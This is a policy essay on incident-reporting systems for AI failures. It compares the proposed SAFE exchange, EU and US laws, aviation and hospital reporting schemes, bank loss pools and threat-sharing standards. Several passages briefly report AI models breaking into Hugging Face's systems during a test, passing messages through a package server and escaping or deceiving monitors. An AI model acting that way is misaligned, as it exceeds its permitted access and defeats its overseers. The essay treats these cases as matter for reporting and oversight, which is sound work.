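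SAFE would not have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI connect their halves of the July incident. Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday, 16 July, so a first report four business days later would have reached the exchange on 22 July, the day after OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. The instruction to tell affected organisations quickly would not have helped either, because neither company yet knew whom to tell. An exchange needs searchable traces within hours to connect two halves of an incident, but the full report can follow later.

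SAFE would help more with learning from incidents after they happen. It would review the whole system around a model, including its safeguards, tools, monitoring and staff, and look for failures that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation expects it to publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that others can use directly. Most companies would benefit more from a rule that detects agents passing messages through a package server than from another account of how OpenAI's agents did it.

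### Who is outside SAFE

OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance when it made the proposal, although their models had caused the incidents that prompted it. Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that Google was also absent from the launch. Without these companies, SAFE would receive reports mainly from companies that use models or are harmed by them.

Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers", which would let them learn from the exchange without turning it into a regulator. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina objects that the draft gives no role to any international public institution. Accascina argues that the founding members will have settled what counts as an incident by the end of a pilot phase, and that countries joining later would have to accept that definition. Accascina proposes keeping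 individual reports confidential but making the lessons public by default, and says the company involved should not decide alone whether publication is safe.

Accascina seems right about the lessons, because many organisations that run AI models will never join an exchange and cannot apply a fix that only members may read. The larger claim, that international bodies should have a say from the beginning, is harder to judge. Those bodies could spread the findings to more countries, but waiting for them to agree on what to count could also delay an exchange that its founders drafted in about a week.

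SAFE also offers companies no legal protection for what they disclose. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams may be willing because they already exchange information about attacks, but a company's lawyers will also see the report and may be more reluctant.

SAFE is still a proposal. On 14 September the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that the Open Secure AI Alliance had joined it. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists SAFE as its current request for comments and gives no launch date. There is no sign that the exchange has received a report.

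### Sharing among the largest developers

The companies missing from SAFE already have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about exploitable flaws in their models, threats from people who misuse the models, and worrying new capabilities. The agreement focuses on dangers to national security and public safety, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

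In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is voluntary, continuous and often informal. A developer might tell competitors about a new way of defeating safeguards, or brief a government agency on early test results, before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority after an event that meets some threshold. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, makes the same distinction and describes the purpose of sharing as collective learning and prevention.

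The division is useful because companies will share a problem they suspect but only partly understand sooner if doing so does not count as a formal admission. But the arrangement is confidential, so outsiders have little evidence of how often members use it or whether it has prevented anything. It also includes few organisations. A hospital that discovers a fault in a product built on a member's model can use the arrangement only through its supplier.

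A governance event record could connect early warnings to formal reports. If a developer signed and hashed its warning when sending it, and later had to file a formal report, it could show the authority exactly what it had known and when. The same record could hurt a company that knew early and did nothing, so members may prefer to keep their warnings informal.

### What the law requires

Legal duties differ mainly in how much harm must occur before a company has to report.

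| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
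| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The same | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for those models (voluntary) | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by the model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
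| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incident involving a large developer's frontier model | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers agreed to postpone them. New York amended its act after the legislature passed it, and the amended version follows California's more closely.

Companies that sign the EU code must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under California's law, a report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports.

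Both systems limit disclosure of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its emergency office must produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The EU act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not prohibit them from using a report against the company that sent it.

The United States began a federal process in October 2026. The arrangements Hoefer describes are for developers, so a hospital that uses a model it did not build has no obvious place in them.

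None of the AI laws in the table requires companies to report ordinary near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents more broadly to include them, and lists uses for such reports, including finding new risks, testing whether safeguards work, and setting insurance premiums. A regulator that receives reports only of disasters can do little of this, because there are too few disasters and the safeguards have failed in every one.

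### One hospital, several reports

Suppose the hospital is in the EU and its assistant also counts as a medical device, as software that guides treatment often does. The supplier built the assistant on a general-purpose model from a large Californian developer. On 9 November the hospital knows of 14 unsafe recommendations but no harm. On 16 November it finds that a patient sent home on the assistant's recommendation has suffered serious harm.

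| Channel | 9 November: near miss | 16 November: serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical device rules | Supplier reports within 15 days | Supplier updates its report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No report | No separate report of the harm, even once the rules apply |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | No report | Developer reports within 15 days of learning that its model was involved |
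| California's SB 53 | No report | No report |
| SAFE, as proposed | No report | No report |

EU medical device law, the oldest set of rules in the table, has the lowest threshold. It covers malfunctions that "might have led" to death or a serious decline in someone's health, so the near miss counts even though nurses caught every case. The AI Act covers only events that did lead to harm. Suppliers of medical devices report harm to patients under the device rules and use the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, so they don't have to report the same harm to patients twice.

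If the assistant were not a medical device, nobody would have to report the 14 cases to any authority under these rules. Once the postponed duties begin, the supplier would have to report the later harm under the AI Act. The hospital would tell the supplier first and then the authority, so two organisations would describe the same event.

California's law does not cover the harm to the patient because bad advice is not a loss of control. SAFE excludes the whole case because it covers security incidents, and the assistant did not break into any system. The two channels designed specifically for failures of advanced AI therefore miss a fault that could send patients home from every hospital that uses version 4.3.

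If the assistant had also sent a patient's notes to the wrong person, the hospital would normally also have to report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Each deadline runs from its own starting date. The hospital discovers the harm on 16 November, but the developer may not learn that its model was involved until 25 November, and would then have until 10 December to report. A supervisor that compared only the filing dates could wrongly conclude that the developer had reported late.

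### The thresholds and the July break-in

SAFE would clearly have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, but California's law probably did not, because nobody was reported injured. The California law does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion applied, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. The company would still have had a good case for not reporting the break-in.

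The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days began when the company recognised its models' role on 20 or 21 July, a report was due by 26 July at the latest. It is less clear that the code applied, because the AI Act concerns models on the EU market and an unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion.

The strictest reporting rule for this kind of event is in a proposal that OpenAI has not joined. A legal threshold based on injury is a poor fit for agents that break into computers, because the harm may be stolen credentials, and a report is most useful before anyone uses them. High thresholds do have a purpose, since an authority that received a report of every failed test would soon stop reading them.

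### Signed records and exchange between supervisors

AEGIS is the only one of these channels that requires a signed, machine-readable record, and it has no reported use. None of the laws in the table requires a cryptographic signature, a hash of the evidence or a link to an earlier entry. SAFE plans to publish machine-readable policies, but these contain its advice to members, not the reports it receives. A company could still attach a governance event record to an ordinary report. The authority would have no duty to check the record, but the company could later use it to prove what it had sent.

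Supervisors have some power to pass reports on. In the EU, a national authority must immediately tell the European Commission about any serious incident reported under the high-risk rules. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that protects it. California's emergency office may send reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not list foreign authorities as recipients.

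If a Californian developer reported the same fault to California and Brussels, the two authorities might therefore have no regular way to compare the reports. The rules don't give the incident a shared case number either, so the medical device authority, the AI Office and a private exchange could each record it, and adding their totals would count it three times.

Requiring every later report of an incident to include the hash of the first, as Sato's draft does, would solve much of this. The hospital's supplier and the model's developer could then write different accounts for different authorities, who could still tell that the accounts concerned the same patient.

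## Confidential reporting in aviation and health care

A shared hash links accounts of the same event, but it also ties them to the organisation that signed first. By contrast, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, collects accounts of mistakes, often from the people who made them, and then destroys the information that identifies the reporters.

### One report through NASA's system

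Gabriel Accascina, the former United Nations official who criticised SAFE, once filed such a report as a pilot. On CircleID, Accascina recalls that another radio call blocked the words in a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Accascina's aircraft then clipped the corner of controlled airspace. Nobody was hurt, but the same misunderstanding could have been fatal on another day.

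A pilot in that position fills in a form online or on paper. The pilot gives their name and contact details on a strip at the top and describes what happened in the rest of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event into one record and may telephone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA stamps the strip with the date of receipt and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. The analysts remove identifying details from the text, and NASA then destroys the original.

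The reports are thoroughly stripped of identifying details. According to *Secret is safe*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), so many reports replace the airport's name with "ZZZ" that pilots joke about the traffic there. The public database holds only the reports that analysts select for detailed coding, about 7 per cent of the total by AOPA's account. NASA keeps a broad classification of the rest.

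When a report describes a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it, but NASA cannot order a repair. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, found that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern.

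NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one alert per 280 reports. NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but in February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

### What the reporter gets in return

Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

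The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller. It may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
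- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules or the aviation statutes in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA cannot tell the FAA who filed a report, because it no longer knows, but the pilot can choose to do so, using the returned strip as proof. The first condition can rule out the waiver even when a pilot did not act deliberately. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which judges found that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply.

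Under the waiver, a single report originally protected everyone involved in the event, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). The FAA complained that this had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. In 1979, the head of the FAA proposed ending the waiver. After protests from pilots, controllers and Congress, the FAA kept it only for the person who files the report and excluded people with earlier violations.

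People have more reason to report in exchange for a waiver if they might otherwise be caught. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without anyone filing a report, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies volunteer. If outsiders can't see a company's failures, the company has little reason to reveal them in exchange for a waiver.

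### Why the regulator does not receive the reports

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountain and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

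The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but it failed. According to AOPA, it received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun's account implies that it received a few, since it says the volume rose about tenfold once NASA took over. The pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the information, and the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to act as an "honest broker". NASA also bars ASRS analysts and managers from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

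The NASA paper *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* points out that the FAA's programme had already offered a limited waiver of punishment. The waiver was therefore not enough while the regulator received the reports. An earlier FAA scheme for near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971, suggests that a waiver was still necessary. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the scheme closed. Neither episode was a controlled experiment, and pilots had other reasons to distrust the FAA, including a belief that it had manipulated data from the earlier scheme. But together the two episodes suggest that people need both a promise of leniency and a recipient they trust.

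*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviews nine American industries and finds few incident reporting schemes that pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite designs. AI supervisors that want to punish failures and collect near misses through the same office may face the same conflict.

Another NASA paper, *ASRS*, warns that when reports stay with a company, it may suppress findings that embarrass it or help its competitors, and other companies can't learn from what it doesn't share. That was the situation before the TWA crash.

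### Flight recorders instead of memory

The FAA and the aviation industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) in 2007. It draws on data recorded automatically during flights, because pilots cannot report mistakes that nobody on board noticed. ASIAS began with only a few airlines, according to an FAA (2021) report to Congress. By April 2019 it had 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2019).

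The data go to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, not directly to the regulator. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes agreements in which airlines give analysts network access to de-identified recordings and staff reports. Airlines with an approved flight-data programme must give the FAA aggregate figures, but the FAA's *Supporting Statement A* says sharing with ASIAS is voluntary.

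Since 2010, recorders have also let an airline compare its own operations with a combined figure for other airlines without seeing any competitor's data. ASRS cannot provide such a figure because people choose what to report, so its reports are not a representative sample. But a recorder can show only that an aircraft descended too early, not that the crew misread a chart, so ASIAS also includes staff reports. The triage hospital would need both kinds of evidence too, because its logs cover all 900 cases but only a nurse can explain why a piece of advice looked wrong.

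Having the data is not enough to prevent accidents. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. A review by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, found that aeroplanes and helicopters on two nearby routes had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and within 500 feet 348 times (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

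An NTSB investigator told the board that the FAA had mostly reviewed such events one at a time for rule violations, and so had missed the pattern. The investigator added that managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made the facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

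Even counts of near misses vary by source. Flying magazine reported over 15,000 at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 of them extremely close. Homendy's total was far lower, though it covered a longer period. The NTSB has asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

The accident also involved the kind of failure Accascina had reported. The controller told the helicopter to "pass behind" the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The industry had known about this hazard for decades but had not fixed it. The FAA published a standard in 1994 for radio equipment that prevents such blocking, but only one manufacturer had ever obtained approval under it.

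### Privilege in American hospitals

Hospitals in the United States can report failures under their own names because the reports are legally privileged. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send accounts and analyses of its failures to a patient safety organisation (PSO), an expert body listed by a federal agency. The act generally prevents courts from ordering the disclosure of this "patient safety work product" or admitting it as evidence. The PSO knows which hospital sent the material, so it can ask the hospital questions and compare it with others.

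The privilege does not cover the underlying facts or original documents such as medical records and bills. Patients and their lawyers can still obtain these documents, and a hospital cannot protect them by sending copies to a PSO. The privilege also has exceptions, including one for evidence of a crime, once a judge has reviewed the evidence in private. If the triage hospital were American, a patient's lawyer could still obtain the patient's notes, but probably not the analysis the hospital prepared for its PSO to explain why the assistant had ignored a test result.

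The hardest disputes concern documents that serve two purposes. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep, even though the hospital had placed them in its confidential system. A federal appeals court read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), rejecting a lower court's view that it covers only documents made solely for a PSO.

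A hospital that wants to send governance event records to its supervisor should therefore keep them separate from its confidential analysis. It could put the time of the suspension and the number of overrides in the record it sends to the supervisor, and its discussion of who should have noticed sooner in the one it sends to the PSO.

PSOs can also use shared definitions, called the Common Formats, that separate three categories AI forms often combine. An incident is an event that reached the patient, whether or not it did harm. A near miss is an event that did not reach the patient, and an unsafe condition is a circumstance that makes an event more likely. Under these definitions, the 14 overridden recommendations would be near misses, and version 4.3 would have been an unsafe condition as soon as the hospital installed it. A bad discharge that did no harm would count as an incident under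 the Common Formats but not under the OECD's definition.

### Public reports on medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, publishes reports that name the product and its manufacturer. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Anyone can search the reports, so a hospital can find out whether others have had trouble with the same device. But manufacturers have less reason to be candid, because their customers, competitors and opponents in court can read what they file.

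Many reports arrive late. In a 2025 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71 per cent arrived within 30 days, 4.5 per cent took 31 to 180 days, and 9 per cent took longer. The remaining 15 per cent or so had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late.

A signed record with required date fields would address part of this problem. Software could reject reports without a valid date, and a witness could confirm when the manufacturer sent each report. Neither step would reveal an incident that the manufacturer never reported.

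### More reports do not mean fewer accidents

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives around 25 times as many, although flying has not become 25 times more dangerous. The annual total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. These counts depend on how much people fly and how willing they are to report, as well as on how often things go wrong.

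Repairs are better evidence. In the first quarter of ASRS's operation, Billings recorded 130 alerts and 108 responses, with action under way on 70 of the alerts. Eisenbraun describes a pilot near Las Vegas whom controllers had cleared to descend to 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA told it about the problem. The change probably made the approach safer, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

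The evidence for ASIAS is similar. Its analysis of terrain warnings led the industry to adopt three new safety measures in 2009. ASIAS's *About* page also lists an 83 per cent fall in commercial aviation's fatal accident rate, but the industry reported that fall in 2007, the year ASIAS began, so ASIAS cannot have caused it.

The main evidence that patient safety organizations (PSOs) work is the opinion of hospitals that use them. The inspector general of the US health department surveyed hospitals for a 2019 report and found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a PSO. Of these hospitals, 80 per cent said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent future events. Hospitals that pay for a service may be inclined to rate it well, and the survey did not compare their rates of harm with those of other hospitals.

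### Combining anonymity with a signature

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify or validate reports. An analyst can telephone the reporter, and a second pilot may independently describe the same hazard, which partly makes up for the lack of verification. Once NASA has returned the identification strip to the reporter, however, nobody can ask further questions or hold anyone to what the report says. By contrast, a signed governance event record still identifies the hospital that submitted it, so a supervisor or a plaintiff's lawyer can question the hospital a year later.

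Part of the conflict disappears if the hospital signs the record in its own name while the nurses stay anonymous. But nurses also need a way to report without going through the hospital, since managers can discourage reports, as they did at the airport. A hospital may also want to warn others about a near miss without being named. Two arrangements could let it do so and still show that the warning is genuine. Both use established cryptography, but neither has any reported use for AI incident records.

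The hospital signs its record and sends it to an exchange, which checks the signature, asks questions and merges duplicate reports. The exchange then writes a de-identified version, signs it and states what it checked, for example that a licensed hospital had signed the original on 9 November. It cannot pass on the hospital's signature, because the signature would identify the hospital and would not match the edited text.

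Before deleting the original, the exchange gives the hospital a signed and dated receipt containing a salted commitment to the original. Like NASA's strip, the receipt helps the hospital prove that it reported. If a supervisor later asks whether it reported in time, the hospital can show the receipt, its own copy of the original and the salt. Everyone else has to trust the exchange, and a thief or a court could obtain the hospital's name before the exchange deletes it.

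The hospital can also hide its name from the exchange by using a credential that proves its membership. The credential relies on a blind signature, a method the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. The signer signs a document without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper that copies the signature onto the document inside.

The hospital first creates a new key pair for a single report and hashes the public key to get a number, *m*. The exchange has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a private key *d*. All arithmetic is modulo *N*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N*.

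| Step | Calculation | Toy example with *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital hides *m* with a secret random number *r* | *b* = *m* × *r*^*e* | *m* = 5, *r* = 2: 5 × 8 = 40, remainder 7 |
| The exchange confirms that the hospital is a member and signs *b* | *b*^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r* | 7^7 leaves remainder 28 |
| The hospital divides by *r* to get a signature on *m* | *s* = *m*^*d* | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 |
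| Anyone can check the signature | *s*^*e* = *m* | 14^3 = 2,744, remainder 5 |

The exchange has seen 7 and 28 but not 5 or 14, so it cannot link the finished signature to the hospital that asked for it. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The hospital later signs its report with the new private key and sends it with the matching public key and *s*, through a channel that hides its network address. The exchange can tell that the report comes from a member but not which one. The hospital can sign corrections with the same key, so readers can connect them to the original. If it wants credit for the report, it can prove that it holds the private key.

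The hospital should collect its credentials well in advance, because requesting one the day before a report arrives would reveal it as the sender. The exchange should limit how many credentials each member gets, or one member could flood it with reports. The exchange cannot call an anonymous sender or expel one that lies. A related method, the group signature, would make expulsion possible by letting a designated party, such as a court, identify the signer, but members would have to trust that party.

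| Arrangement | Who can identify the sender | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature | Every receiver | Reports the law requires |
| Intermediary | The exchange, until it deletes the name | Near misses that need follow-up questions |
| Blind signature | Nobody, unless the sender chooses | Members that distrust the exchange |
| Group signature | The designated party | Warnings that could do serious damage if false |

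For hospitals, the intermediary is probably the best choice, because its analysts can ask what happened and remove details that would identify the sender. A credential hides only the sender's name, so if three members use version 4.3 and one has just suspended it, the others can guess who sent the warning. The largest AI developers would have the same problem, because a report from "one of five companies" about a model that can break into other computers would not stay anonymous for long.

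## How banks and security teams pool incident data

Members are harder to identify in a larger group. More than 80 banks report their own costly mistakes to ORX, a member-owned, not-for-profit association, and can read about other members' mistakes without seeing any names. According to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*, the pool contains over a million events, with total losses of more than €500 billion.

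### Why rival banks share their losses

ORX collects operational losses, which come from fraud, failed systems or staff errors rather than from bad loans. The usual threshold is €20,000, according to Operational Risk Intelligence's *Working with ORX Data*, an unsigned guide for bank analysts.

Banks have to describe their losses in the same terms, or one might file a failed payment system under "technology" and another might file the same failure under "compensation to customers". ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) set out common categories for the business line, type of event, product, process and cause, with extra details for large losses. ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011) explained that members may keep their own definitions for internal records and need the common ones only for what they submit. Hospitals could likewise keep AI logs in their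 own terms and translate only the entries they share.

Every quarter, member banks upload their losses to ORX, which checks the quality of the data before any member sees it. Members then receive benchmarks and a line-by-line list of events that they can download and analyse. The list leaves out the banks' names, but members can still recognise a famous loss. One trader cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, and any banker would have recognised an unnamed entry of that size.

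Competing banks contribute because each has too few large losses of its own to estimate how likely the next one is. A bank sees small frauds all the time, but it may lose €100 million in a single event only once in decades. ORX tells prospective members that they could not build such deep data on their own, and it gives the global data only to members. Banks also needed outside data to comply with Basel II, the international capital rules of the 2000s, which required it of any bank that used its own model to calculate capital for operational losses. Later rules dropped those models, but banks still contribute.

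Contributing data also carries little risk for banks. The founders based ORX in Switzerland because of its confidentiality laws, according to *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*, and a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that another bank paid an invoice twice. AI developers have more to lose, because an account of how a model escaped from a test can also reveal what the model can do.

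An AI exchange could not adopt ORX's rules unchanged. The 14 unsafe discharges that the hospital's nurses stopped caused no financial loss, so they would never reach a threshold set in euros. A quarterly cycle is also too slow for warnings, since other hospitals might not hear about version 4.3 until the new year. There is also no proof that pooling prevents losses. Banks reported their lowest losses in five years in ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), but losses might have been as low without ORX.

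### Sharing the traces of an attack

Security teams need to hear about an attack while it is still happening. Since 1999, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) has passed warnings between banks, insurers and other financial firms. If one bank finds that a fraudulent email links to a certain web address, the others can block that address before the same email reaches them.

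Two standards let software handle most of this sharing. STIX is a format for describing threats, and TAXII is a protocol for delivering the descriptions. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for, such as a web address or the hash of a malicious file, and the time from which it is valid. Other STIX objects describe the malicious software, the flaw it exploits or the group behind it, and links show how the objects are related. A TAXII server stores the objects in collections, and each member's software regularly retrieves new ones.

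A STIX indicator could have carried the hostname that helped connect the Hugging Face and OpenAI investigations in July. STIX would suit the hospital less well, because its designers built it to describe attackers. In version 2.1, the incident object is a placeholder with little more than a name and a description. The hospital would have to add its own fields for the model version, the overrides and the harm, and other hospitals would have to update their software to read them.

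### What the Traffic Light Protocol cannot enforce

Members also need to know who they may share a message with. Many security teams show this by labelling messages under the Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The current version, from 2022, has four colours and a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may read the message |
|---|---|
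| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber, strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The hospital could mark its warning about version 4.3 green so that hospitals could forward it to each other. It could mark the exact wording that triggers the fault amber+strict and send it only to the supplier.

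The label is a request and does not encrypt anything, so a recipient can forward a red message as easily as a clear one. An amber message can also reach many people, since a large security company may decide that thousands of its clients need to know. A court can order a company to hand over a message of any colour, and the protocol does not override freedom of information laws. It also does not restrict how recipients use what they read, so a supervisor could open an investigation because of a red message without showing it to anybody.

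The system depends on the threat that a member who leaks may stop receiving messages. That threat works in a group whose members know each other, but it is weaker if nobody can tell who leaked. If the hospital signed the label together with the record, a recipient could not change the label from red to green unnoticed. The signature would not prevent a leak, though, and it would let outsiders confirm that a leaked record was genuine.

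### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free US government service based on STIX and TAXII, has operated since 2016. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it to pass indicators and countermeasures between federal agencies, companies, state governments and foreign partners. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security.

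| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and countermeasures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators depended even more on a few contributors. In 2022, a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped taking part. FedScoop reported that CISA attributed the withdrawal to unspecified security concerns about moving information from the agency's system into AIS.

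The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, a security platform that joined in March and passed on its customers' data. It supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in the federal collection. If it put the same indicators into both, the yearly total includes them twice.

The inspector general blamed weak recruitment. CISA had no adequate plan to attract or keep participants, and it had not fully carried out an earlier recommendation to make one. DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress in improving the quality of the information CISA shared in 2019 and 2020. Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

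Users who spoke to the inspector general's staff called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the staff approached gave feedback. Those who had stopped paying attention to AIS had little reason to answer. None of the reasons in the report concerns the format, which worked throughout, so the drafts for AI records could solve every technical problem and still attract no participants. An exchange should publish how many members contribute and how often someone acts on a record, as well as its volume, because volume alone would have made 2024 look like a year of tenfold growth for AIS.

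### A legal protection that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The latest renewal was part of a temporary funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*) and runs until 11 December 2026.

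A ten-year renewal of the act has support from both parties, the Trump administration's cyber officials and 35 business groups. The House of Representatives included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to limit government pressure over what people post on social media. A change in the committee's leadership could break the deadlock in 2027, but the act is due to expire before then.

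The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, has not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). But he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that were not yet sharing. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because existing members already have contracts and trusted contacts, while a newcomer's lawyers first ask what the law protects.

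Daniel also believes that the act's definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would like Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Even then, the act would probably not protect the hospital, because it covers information about cyber threats and security flaws, and version 4.3 gave bad advice without anyone attacking it. Lawmakers who want hospitals to share such faults would need a definition that does not depend on an attacker.

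### One template for Europe's financial supervisors

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers, investment firms, crypto companies and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. They all use the same template and report in three stages.

| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after it becomes aware of it | What the firm knows so far |
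| Intermediate | 72 hours after the initial report | More detail, including the clients and transactions affected |
| Final | One month after the latest intermediate report | Causes, repairs and costs |

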